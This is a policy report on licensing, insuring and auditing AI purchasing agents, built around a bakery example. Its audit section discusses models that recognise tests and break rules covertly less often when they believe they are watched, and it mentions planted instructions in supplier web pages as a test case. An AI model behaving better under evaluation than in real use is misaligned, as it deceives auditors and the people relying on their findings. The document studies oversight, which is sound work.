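Congress may replace some of these laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licences. Large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. This would guarantee IVOs customers, which SB 813 does not, but those customers would be model developers rather than the bakery's provider.

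The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Illinois's audit duty would be an obvious candidate for preemption because it applies directly to developers. California's two laws are harder to classify because they regulate auditors and require nothing of developers. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI would prefer federal assessments but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

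### Would competing bodies win clients by being lenient?

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that private certifiers could start a "race to the bottom". A provider choosing between two private regulators will be tempted by the more lenient one. The stricter one then loses clients and has to relax its rules or close.

Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want their rules to attract clients, and thinks this is partly a benefit because it encourages them to find cheaper ways to achieve the same result. But she argues that a private regulator whose clients miss the outcome the government set would lose its licence and all its business, and that its competitors would have a reason to report it. She adds that public regulators also face pressures, such as campaign donations and the hope of a later job in industry. She concludes that the risk of capture, in which a regulator serves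 the firms it oversees, is probably no higher with private regulators and may be lower.

The threat of losing its licence deters a private regulator only if the government is likely enough to act. Suppose leniency would earn the regulator an extra $5 million a year, and its whole business is worth $40 million. Leniency would lose money on average only if the yearly chance of losing the licence were above 12.5%. If the government would impose only a $10 million fine, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 50%. The government might well prefer a fine if one private regulator served 60% of the market, because closing it would leave most agents without a regulator. Hadfield therefore wants enough competitors in each field, and rules that let clients take their data to another private regulator.

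### Credit ratings, medical devices and ships

Credit rating agencies show how private assessment can fail. Companies that sell bonds usually pay for the ratings and can choose the agency. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that competition from a third agency, Fitch, led Moody's and Standard & Poor's to give corporate bonds higher ratings and made those ratings worse at predicting defaults.

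Credit rating agencies operated without the test of outcomes that Hadfield proposes. A 2006 US law let the SEC oversee them but prohibited it from regulating the substance of their ratings or their methods. Standard & Poor's agreed only in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims over ratings it had given before the 2008 financial crisis, and it stayed in business. In a separate case that year, the SEC barred it from rating one type of commercial mortgage security for 12 months. A government could similarly bar a licensing body from licensing one kind of agent, and might be more willing to do that than to ban the body completely.

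Another remedy is to change who pays the AI evaluators. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A pool that also assigned the evaluators would stop a provider from shopping for a lenient one, but it would remove much of the competition that Hadfield wants.

In the European Union, private certifiers approve most higher-risk medical devices under government supervision. The manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French company PIP, which secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The certifier announced its inspections in advance, and PIP hid the evidence until French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. About 300,000 women had received the implants. In 2012, British journalists posed as the makers of a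 badly designed artificial hip and found a certifier willing to approve it.

The EU responded with unannounced inspections of manufacturers and much closer checks on the certifiers. Many certifiers left the market or did not meet the new rules, and only 36 had qualified by early 2023. They could not process all the applications in time, so the EU extended the deadline for some older devices from 2024 to as late as the end of 2028. Strict supervision can therefore leave too few private licensing bodies, and a government will hesitate to suspend any of them if it needs them all.

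Shipping has a better safeguard against lenient private inspectors, because courts can hold them responsible for accidents. Private classification societies inspect ships for the governments that register them, but shipowners pay the societies and can switch between them, which gives the societies a reason to be lenient. The tanker *Erika* had changed societies before it broke up off Brittany in 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts later held its last society, RINA, partly responsible.

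Port officials inspect visiting ships themselves, whoever certified them. In Europe and the North Atlantic, port authorities publish a table of how often they detain ships for faults that a society should have caught. A ship from a society with a poor record is more likely to count as high-risk, and high-risk ships are inspected about every six months, rather than every two to three years for low-risk ones. An owner who chooses a lenient society may therefore face more delays. The leading societies have also agreed to pass on a ship's record when the ship moves between them, and the new society must make sure that overdue repairs are done.

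A government could do much the same for purchasing agents. It could place test orders at random with the clients of every private regulator and publish the rate of serious mistakes among each regulator's clients. It could test the clients of the worst performers more often, and it could require a provider that switched regulators to bring its full record and fix any known faults first. These checks would cost money, and they would work only for failures that a test order can reveal.

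## What would insurers do with a licence?

An insurer covering the provider of the bakery's agent promises to pay for certain losses the agent causes, up to a limit. It would care about a licence if licensed agents led to fewer or smaller claims. Insurers cannot yet ask for a general agent licence, but some already rely on private tests and certificates in a similar way.

Two kinds of policy matter here. Liability insurance pays people the policyholder has harmed, such as a supplier with an unpaid bill. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of flour the bakery bought by mistake and cannot use.

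### What an underwriter can do

If the provider applies for $1 million of liability cover, the insurer could refuse unless the agent has a licence. A refusal has little effect on a provider that can trade without insurance, but it can stop one whose customers insist on cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, gives an example from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. The ports checked that tankers were insured, and wholesalers would have to do the same for agents.

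The insurer could also charge less to cover a licensed agent. It could match its coverage to the licence, for example by covering orders of up to $2,000 and excluding purchases on trade credit. Or it could set its own conditions, such as keeping logs for three years and telling the insurer before changing the model. If the provider broke a condition, the insurer might refuse to pay, and the supplier would have to recover its money from the provider, which may be unable to pay.

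Inspection can show whether the provider keeps its promises. The insurer, or a testing firm it hires, could try to trick the agent before the insurer issues the policy and again during the year. These tests cost money, so a bakery paying a few hundred dollars for its own policy would probably have to fill in a questionnaire instead.

The policy would also need a rule for when a licence lapses. The provider could have a duty to report a suspension within a day, or the insurer could watch the registry itself. It would be better to stop covering new customers immediately but go on paying injured suppliers until the last stored licence check has expired. Wholesalers relying on day-old checks could still accept 20,000 orders from the agent after the licensing body withdraws its licence. If all cover ended at once, those orders would be uninsured just after the agent had been judged unsafe.

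All this requires information that insurers mostly lack. CSIS reports that insurers cannot see which models their clients run, what clients use them for, or whether the safeguards clients describe exist. It draws on a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that generative AI fails three of the nine usual tests of whether a risk is insurable. Insurers do not know how large the worst loss could be or how often losses will happen, and they know much less than their clients about how the clients use AI. A registry that listed each agent's scope, approved versions and incidents would help most with this last problem. After some years, its records would also show how often agents fail, but the registry would not limit the worst loss.

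### Would a lower premium pay for an audit?

Suppose an unlicensed agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and meeting the licence requirements would halve that chance. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the size of the loss, would fall from $10,000 to $5,000 a year.

If the insurer passed on the whole reduction, the provider would save $5,000 a year. But premiums also cover the insurer's costs and profit. If claims make up 60% of premiums, the premium would fall from about $16,700 to $8,300, saving the provider about $8,300 a year. A licence that required a $20,000 audit every year would still cost the provider far more than it saved in premiums.

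On expected loss alone, the audit would break even if the possible loss were $4 million. It could also break even if several policyholders shared it. Four firms that used the same audited product and each faced the $1 million risk would together save $20,000, although the provider would have to raise prices to recover its costs. Sharing is plausible for a product with 10,000 customers.

A provider may also want the licence to win contracts that require insurance. If a supermarket chain bought only from insured providers, and insurers covered only licensed agents, one contract could pay for the audit many times over. A discount of a few thousand dollars would change little for small providers, so insurers would influence them mainly by deciding whom to cover.

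The insurer would also struggle to confirm that the licence halves the risk. In a year, it would expect five large claims from 1,000 licensed agents and ten from 1,000 unlicensed ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance. After five years it would expect 25 and 50, which would be fairly convincing, but by then most providers would have replaced their models several times. To estimate the licence's effect on large, rare losses, the insurer would have to rely on test results and on smaller errors, which happen often enough to compare.

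### When one faulty model causes every claim

An insurer normally reduces its uncertainty by covering many clients. Take 1,000 unlicensed agents with the same 1% chance of a $1 million loss. The average cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is

$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million.

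The total would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. An insurer can plan for that.

Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on one model, and the 1% is the chance that it fails for all of them at once. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. If it saved $10 million of premiums each year, it would need a century to save $1 billion.

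The insurer cannot wait a century, so it would need $1 billion available from the start, either its own or from a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). Suppose investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk. That adds $80 million a year to the $10 million of expected claims, so each of the 1,000 policyholders would pay about $90,000 a year instead of $10,000. A licence that halved the chance of failure would lower the premium only to $85,000, because a failure would still cost $1 billion.

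Insurers have the same worry about real AI models. In *The coverage gap*, aicentral reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He said it could not manage a failure in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once. Real portfolios fall between the two calculations, since some failures come from the shared model and others from one provider's settings.

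An insurer can protect itself by capping what it pays for any single cause. With a cap of $100 million, each of the 1,000 policyholders in the example would recover only a tenth of its loss. The insurer could also limit how many clients it accepts on one model. A registry would help with this, because the agent profile that Hadfield and colleagues propose would list the underlying model. But licensing could also make the problem worse if licensing bodies approved only agents built on the two or three models with the best test results, because more agents would then depend on the same models.

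### AIUC-1, a certificate linked to insurance

AIUC-1, a voluntary certification standard already in use, is the closest thing to an insurer's licence for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, wrote it. Fortune (2025) reported that the company announced $15 million of initial funding in July 2025 and wants to supply insurance, audits and certificates for agents.

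The standard has 51 requirements on matters such as data leaks, false statements and unauthorised actions, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that has the certificate. The requirements are backed by 130 more detailed controls. Half of these are mandatory, and the other half depend on what the agent does.

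*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC authorised, describes the certification process. AIUC looks for gaps in the provider's safeguards and works with the provider to close them. It then attacks the live system, for example with prompt injection, to see whether the safeguards hold. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. This usually takes four to eight weeks. BSI also offers the controls audit, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, so providers can choose their auditor.

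A certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor repeats the full audit every year. Quarterly testing is much better than a single test before launch, but a provider that changes its model every month could release two new versions between tests. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser therefore advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the provider decides what to submit.

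Zeltser's larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies before 2008. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost AIUC directly. The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC bore half of a $1 million loss, it would have a strong reason to fail a weak agent, but if it earned only a commission and another insurer paid, it might still profit from a lenient test for years.

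ElevenLabs reports that it was the first company with live insurance backed by AIUC-1, after its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The announcement does not name the insurer or give the price, coverage limit or pass rate. If the agents had passed every test, a failure rate above about 0.05% would be unlikely in similar situations.

Companies that build agents on ElevenLabs's platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Limebear reports that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. Sharing the work could make an audit affordable for small firms. But a flaw in the shared safeguards could affect every customer at once, and ElevenLabs counts more than three million voice agents on the platform.

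### Policies on sale and policies announced

Armilla (2026) sells liability policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, with limits of up to $25 million per client. The policies cover claims caused by an agent's wrong decisions or misuse of tools, and each comes with a certification of the client's AI system. The company tests a model for weaknesses before agreeing to cover it, and it turns down anything to do with medical diagnosis or mental health, according to Newsmax. It already does this screening without a public licence to rely on. Its announcement does not give the number of policies sold or claims paid.

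The wording of such policies can leave gaps. Under a joint arrangement, Armilla covers losses from an AI system's behaviour where no cyber event has occurred, and the insurer Chaucer covers those that start with a security breach. If a supplier plants text that makes the bakery's agent overpay, the two insurers might disagree about which kind of loss it was, and the question would have to be settled from the logs.

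Munich Re's *aiSure* describes cover for unexpected errors in a model's daily performance. The company considers it suitable for frequent small losses rather than catastrophes. A provider could promise its bakeries that the agent would get no more than one order in 1,000 wrong, and insure itself against the cost of breaking that promise. The broker Founder Shield can, for a price, extend a policy to an AI system that orders too much stock, according to Newsmax, and this would cover the 400 sacks of flour.

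Several other products had only been announced when their sellers described them. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports a joint product for AI developers. Another is cover for small businesses from HSB, a Munich Re company. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, a US association of insurance agents, describes a third, from the startup Testudo.

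| Cover | Status when described | Who could buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by AIUC-1 | One live policy, reported by ElevenLabs | Firms with certified agents |
| Armilla | On sale since April 2025 | Firms that sell or use AI |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Offered since 2018 | Firms that sell or use AI |
| Mosaic with aiSure | Announced in February 2026, with up to 15 million in euros or US or Canadian dollars | AI developers and vendors |
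| HSB | Announced in March 2026, pending approval by regulators | Small and medium-sized firms, through other insurers |
| Testudo | Planned for the end of 2025 | Firms that use AI bought from others |

Testudo promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits". If clients prefer this, a market in AI insurance could grow without insurers checking anyone's agents.

Insurers still offer only small amounts of cover. Standalone policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million, and premiums run from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Those limits would cover most small commercial disputes, but they are well below the losses a large AI company can face. According to CSIS, OpenAI could reportedly obtain only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement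 from its own funds.

### The exclusion forms of 2026

Most American businesses rely on general liability insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard policy forms, released three optional exclusions from this coverage for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) lists them.

| Form | What it removes when the loss arises from generative AI |
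|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| CG 40 48 | Cover for personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy for products and completed work |

The definition in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". A purchasing agent built on a language model would almost certainly qualify.

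The effect depends on the kind of harm. If the provider's oven agent started a fire, the first form could remove the bakery's cover for an injured customer's claim, and the third could remove the provider's. The 400 sacks of flour are a purely financial loss, which general liability insurance does not usually cover anyway. The provider would claim on its errors and omissions policy, which covers financial harm from professional mistakes. The insurer Berkley has a much wider exclusion for such policies, one that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

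Insurance Services Office wrote both CG 40 48 and CG 35 08, and neither makes an exception for a certified or licensed agent. An insurer could add one by excluding losses from AI "unless the agent held a valid licence at the time". This would probably be the simplest use of a licence in insurance. According to aicentral, the insurer QBE already has a similar clause, which covers fines under the EU's AI Act only for clients that can show they comply with the Act's governance rules.

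It is not clear how many policies now contain the exclusions. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses by April 2026, according to a report by The Information that CSIS cites. But approval does not require an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use one. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Testudo's co-founder had predicted that 95% would adopt them at once, but his company sells alternative cover.

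### Do insurers make their clients safer?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can do much of a regulator's work, and sometimes do it better. An insurer pays when its clients cause harm, so it gains from preventing that harm. It can learn what goes wrong from many firms' claims. It can also reward careful clients, and it may lose money if it sets useless rules. CSIS notes that American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that most states and cities have since adopted model safety codes from such private bodies. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, expect something similar for AI, though two of them founded AIUC and the third consults for it.

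Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that insurers have less reason to reduce risk than this account suggests. An insurer can make a profit by charging more or covering less. Safety research is expensive, and competitors can copy the results. Clients may also leave an insurer that inspects them too closely.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) accepts that such obstacles are common but argues that they disappear for rare, enormous losses, citing nuclear power as a precedent. US nuclear insurers work through a pool, so they share both the cost and the benefit of making reactors safer. Today's AI insurers compete with one another, and one has advertised the absence of audits. Their market looks much more like the one Abraham and Schwarcz describe.

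Cyber insurance is the closest test, because it also covers software that changes quickly and fails in new ways, and the results are mixed. Tech Policy Press says that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, became a standard precaution because insurers were worried about cyberattacks. That is plausible, since many insurers demanded it after ransomware attacks rose around 2020. But when Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at the RAND Corporation examined American cyber policies in 2019, they found that some insurers charged a flat rate and others started from the client's revenue or assets. Only some adjusted the price for the client's security.

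Insurers also learned less from attacks than Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument implies. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and the security researcher Daniel Woods found in 2023 that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing a full report after a breach, because they feared victims would use it in court. The insurer then had little evidence about which safeguard had failed. A licence could avoid this by requiring the provider to report incidents to the licensing body, which could share the reports with insurers after removing the names.

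None of this shows that cyber insurance reduced total losses. American insurers paid out a smaller share of their premiums in 2022 than in 2021, but they had also raised prices steeply, so the drop may reflect higher prices rather than safer clients. CSIS notes that the market took about 20 years to mature and still has no good way to verify clients' security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that making developers liable may not be the best way to make AI safer. It may be fairer to say that insurers are good at spreading precautions that are cheap and easy to check. For purchasing agents, that could be a cap on order size. Insurers have been much worse at finding out which complicated precautions work.

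Insurers also have no reason to prevent harm that nobody has to pay for. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that insurance probably will not work without liability. If the law did not hold the provider liable when its agent did something unforeseeable, the supplier would have no claim and the insurer would have nothing to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that insurance does little about harms that are spread thinly over many people or have no clear cause. If an agent overpaid by 50 cents on each of a million orders, few buyers would notice and none would sue.

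Liability also has an upper limit. An essay in Noema imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and far exceed any insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the disaster could be even worse. The essay suggests using punitive damages, which are meant to punish as well as compensate.

### No licence without insurance

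Instead of letting providers choose whether to insure, a law could make insurance a condition of the licence, as some rules for driverless cars already do. If every insurer then refused to cover an agent, that would amount to a ban.

Insurance is made compulsory mainly so that victims get paid even when the person at fault has no money. Massachusetts required it for car owners in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. In the earlier example of the company with $20,000 in assets, a $500,000 policy would raise the suppliers' recovery from 4% of their losses to 100%. The owners would also pay for some of the risk in advance, through the premium.

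In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 without this requirement, and decided in 2025 to withdraw the proposal. In the US, Congress has not settled who should be liable for harm from the most advanced AI, and Mondaq reports that state insurance regulators are concentrating on how insurers themselves use AI.

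A licensing body would have to decide how much cover to require. The provider's 10,000 copies each place two orders a day of up to $2,000, so together they order at most $40 million of goods a day. If a fault lasted two days before anyone stopped it, up to $80 million of orders could be affected. Suppliers could take back or resell most of the goods, so the loss might be a tenth of that, or $8 million. The provider could buy that much cover today. The full $80 million is more than the largest standalone policies cover, so requiring it could keep every such agent off the market. Faster detection would reduce the cover needed, which gives the provider a financial reason to improve its monitoring.

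The law would also have to specify what the policy covers. Otherwise a provider could satisfy the rule with a cheap policy that excluded harm caused by AI. The insurer should have to pay injured suppliers even if the provider broke a condition of the policy, and could then recover the money from the provider. UK law already makes motor insurers do much the same for accident victims. The insurer should also have to warn the licensing body before cancelling a policy, so that the body can suspend the licence before the cover ends.

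Such a rule would give private insurers a lot of power. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable and need not consider the public interest, but it argues that legislation is often too slow or out of date when it arrives. This is a reasonable defence of voluntary insurance, but it is weaker when the law makes insurance compulsory, because a small provider that every insurer turned down would have no regulator to appeal to. The licensing body could let such a provider post a bond instead, or trade under a much lower spending limit.

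### A government backstop

Compulsory insurance would not solve the problem of the $1 billion year, because no private insurer would want to promise that much for one faulty model. CSIS therefore proposes that Congress prepare a backstop, in which the government would help pay for AI losses too large for the private market. The proposal is modelled partly on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs insurance for nuclear accidents. Under that system, the owners of a damaged reactor first use their private insurance. If that runs out, the owners of all reactors contribute to a shared fund. Congress would have to decide what to do about any remaining damage.

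In a version for agents, insurers could pay the first $100 million of the $1 billion, a levy on all licensed providers could raise the next $400 million, and the government could pay the last $500 million. With a 1% chance of failure each year, the government's share would cost it $5 million a year on average. If the government did not charge for this cover, it would be subsidising the agents.

The backstop would also weaken the insurers' interest in safety. Their expected cost would fall from $10 million a year to $1 million, so they would gain only a tenth as much from preventing the failure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that governments will have to design such backstops with great care. A government could restrict the backstop to licensed agents and charge more for those that run on the most widely used models, since a failure in one of those models would cost the most.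 To set those charges, it would need a register that listed each agent's model. CSIS would support its backstop with a national database of AI incidents and with licensed independent verification organisations, so that insurers could price the risk from evidence.

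## What can auditors find out about an agent already in use?

Suppose the bakery's purchasing agent has been on sale for a year, and the licensing body asks an auditor whether it still keeps to its licence. The auditor's answer will depend on what the provider lets the auditor see, how many of the agent's actions the auditor checks, and who pays for the audit. No such licence exists, so nobody has audited an agent against one. The best evidence comes from audits of AI developers, hiring software and factories.

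### What the auditor would examine

| Evidence | Question about the bakery's agent | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Does it run the approved model with the approved instructions? | A change the provider makes the following day |
| Permissions | Could it spend more than $2,000 or accept credit, even if it never has? | A power it can reach indirectly through another tool |
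| Action logs | What did it order, from whom and at what price? | Anything the provider did not record |
| Incident records | How did the provider respond to complaints? | Mistakes that no customer noticed |
| Live tests | What does it do when a supplier's web page contains planted instructions? | Tricks the auditor did not think of |
| The provider's controls | Who can raise the spending limit, and does anyone check? | Staff who ignore the written procedure |

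The auditor should compare these sources with each other and with outside records. If the log shows 1,000 orders to one wholesaler and the wholesaler has 1,012 invoices, the log is missing 12 orders.

Even an auditor who gets all this right can misjudge the provider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), describes several ways this can happen. A company may have many versions of its system, and the auditor may examine only the safest one. The bakery's provider, for example, might also run a version for a supermarket chain with a limit of $50,000 an order. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. An agent that reads price lists and another that makes payments might each pass their tests, but the first could relay an instruction that a supplier hid in a price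 list to the second. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its staff and how it makes decisions.

### How much access is enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the system requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and lets the auditor retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the model itself, such as source code, training data, documentation and the developer's test results.

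Suppose the bakery's agent favours any supplier whose web page contains a certain odd phrase. An auditor with black-box access would have to guess the phrase, while one with white-box access can measure how small changes in the input affect the model's output and use this to search for inputs that cause trouble. With black-box access, the auditor also can't tell which part of the system is responsible for its behaviour. The model might keep proposing bad orders that a filter blocks, and the auditor would not know how much depended on the filter. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

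*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access and argues that every audit should include at least that much. Black-box tests examine the actual system, which documents may describe wrongly, and the same tests work however the developer built it. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who also consider black-box tests useful but not sufficient.

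A purchasing agent's logs, spending limits and standing instructions show most of what could go wrong with an order, so they would probably be more useful to an auditor than the model's weights. The provider also can't offer white-box access if it rents the model from a developer. The auditor would then have to rely on a separate audit of the model, or ask the developer for access too.

Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses through an interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. Such arrangements were still rare at the end of 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at that time had only the black-box access that ordinary users have.

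### What a deeper audit would cost

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. A higher level means readers can trust the auditor's conclusion more, but it does not mean the company is safer, because the conclusion can be unfavorable at any level.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What could still escape the auditor |
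|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
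| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering, and inspections at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion |

They considered the costs very uncertain and the top two levels not yet achievable when they wrote. They recommend the first level for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In their view, one of the first audits to reach the first level was the research organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

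A $300,000 audit would cost the provider's 10,000 bakeries $30 each. If the provider had only 200 customers, each would pay $1,500, which would put many of them off. An audit of a purchasing agent would probably be cheaper than one of a large developer, since auditors would not have to establish whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### How many actions must an auditor check?

The arithmetic behind the provider's 1,000-order trial applies to audits too. At a failure rate of *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests include at least one failure is

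1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Failure rate | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance that 1,000 tests include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 1% |

An auditor who runs 1,000 tests has a more than 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000 actions. With the 5,835 tests that ElevenLabs reports for its insured agents, the chance of finding it would be 44%.

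The provider's 10,000 copies together place 20,000 real orders a day, so a day and a half of logs contains 30,000 orders. At this failure rate, two bad orders go out every day. The auditor has plenty of orders to examine, but someone has to recognise the bad ones. If a person needs two minutes to compare each order with the bakery's instructions and the market price, checking all 30,000 would take 1,000 hours.

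Software can shorten the search. Suppose it flags the most unusual 1% of orders, and these include 80% of the bad ones. About one in 125 flagged orders is then bad, so the auditor needs to read only about 375 of them for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. The auditor should still read some unflagged orders at random, because the software misses the other 20% of bad orders.

The formula also holds only if every test has the same chance of revealing the failure. If the agent goes wrong only when it reads one wholesaler's price list, even a million tests with other wholesalers will not reveal the failure. The auditor can reduce this problem by sampling from every wholesaler, product type and version of the agent.

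### When a model recognises a test

An AI model may also behave better in tests than in real use if it can tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing. Newer models may well be better at this.

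Recognising a test matters because it can change how a model behaves. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they believed they were being tested.

Suppose the bakery's agent recognises 90% of test orders as tests and handles those perfectly. Of 30,000 tests, only 3,000 would show how it handles real orders, so the chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 orders would fall from 95% to 26%. The auditor would need about 300,000 tests to get back to 95%.

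Volkswagen's engineers deliberately built a similar kind of cheating into its diesel cars. The software detected the official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found they were higher than in the test.

An auditor could do much the same by placing test orders through ordinary bakery accounts, with the cooperation of real wholesalers, and then compare the results with the logs. Suppose the logs show one bad order in 10,000. If the agent behaved the same way in tests, there would be only a 5% chance of finding no bad orders in 30,000 tests.

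Brundage and colleagues want to stop companies from watching the auditor's tests or training on the questions. They suggest hiding distinctive text among the questions so that auditors can later check whether a model has learned it. For the bakery's agent, the logs of real orders would still be the best safeguard, because the model would handle those orders as it handles a test only if it mistook the customers for auditors.

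### Yearly audits, audits after a change, and continuous monitoring

An auditor's conclusion can become outdated within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose checking each part of a company at a pace that matches how quickly it changes. An auditor might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine a new release or a serious incident when it happens, and use software to monitor the settings and behaviour that change constantly.

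| | Access needed | A fault it would probably find | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Documents, staff and a sample of logs | Any employee can raise the spending limit | A bad model that the provider introduces in month two and replaces in month four |
| Audit after a change | Notice of the change, and both versions to compare | A new model misreads price lists | A change the provider does not report, or a supplier's new trick |
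| Continuous monitoring | A live feed of settings and actions | The prices the agent pays suddenly rise | Actions missing from the feed, or a mistake that looks normal |

Suppose an update makes the agent overpay on one order in 10,000, or about two orders a day. A yearly audit would on average take place six months later, after about 365 bad orders. Monitoring software that catches half of the bad orders as they happen has about a 3% chance of missing five in a row, so it would almost certainly raise an alarm within three days.

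It would also raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one good order in 1,000, the provider's staff would get 20 false alarms and one real one a day. They could check all 21, but they might stop taking the alerts seriously. Flagging fewer good orders would help, although the software would probably then miss more bad ones.

Continuous monitoring is less independent if the provider controls the feed, because the provider could send the monitor a clean record and keep the accurate one to itself. An occasional full audit that checks the record against wholesalers' invoices would catch some of this falsification. A sensible licence would therefore combine continuous monitoring of orders with an audit after any major change and a yearly review of the provider's controls.

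Brundage and colleagues also propose "live certification". Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate when one of them changed. This would work well with a licence registry, which could mark the agent "under review" and limit it to small orders until the auditor finished.

### New York's hiring audits

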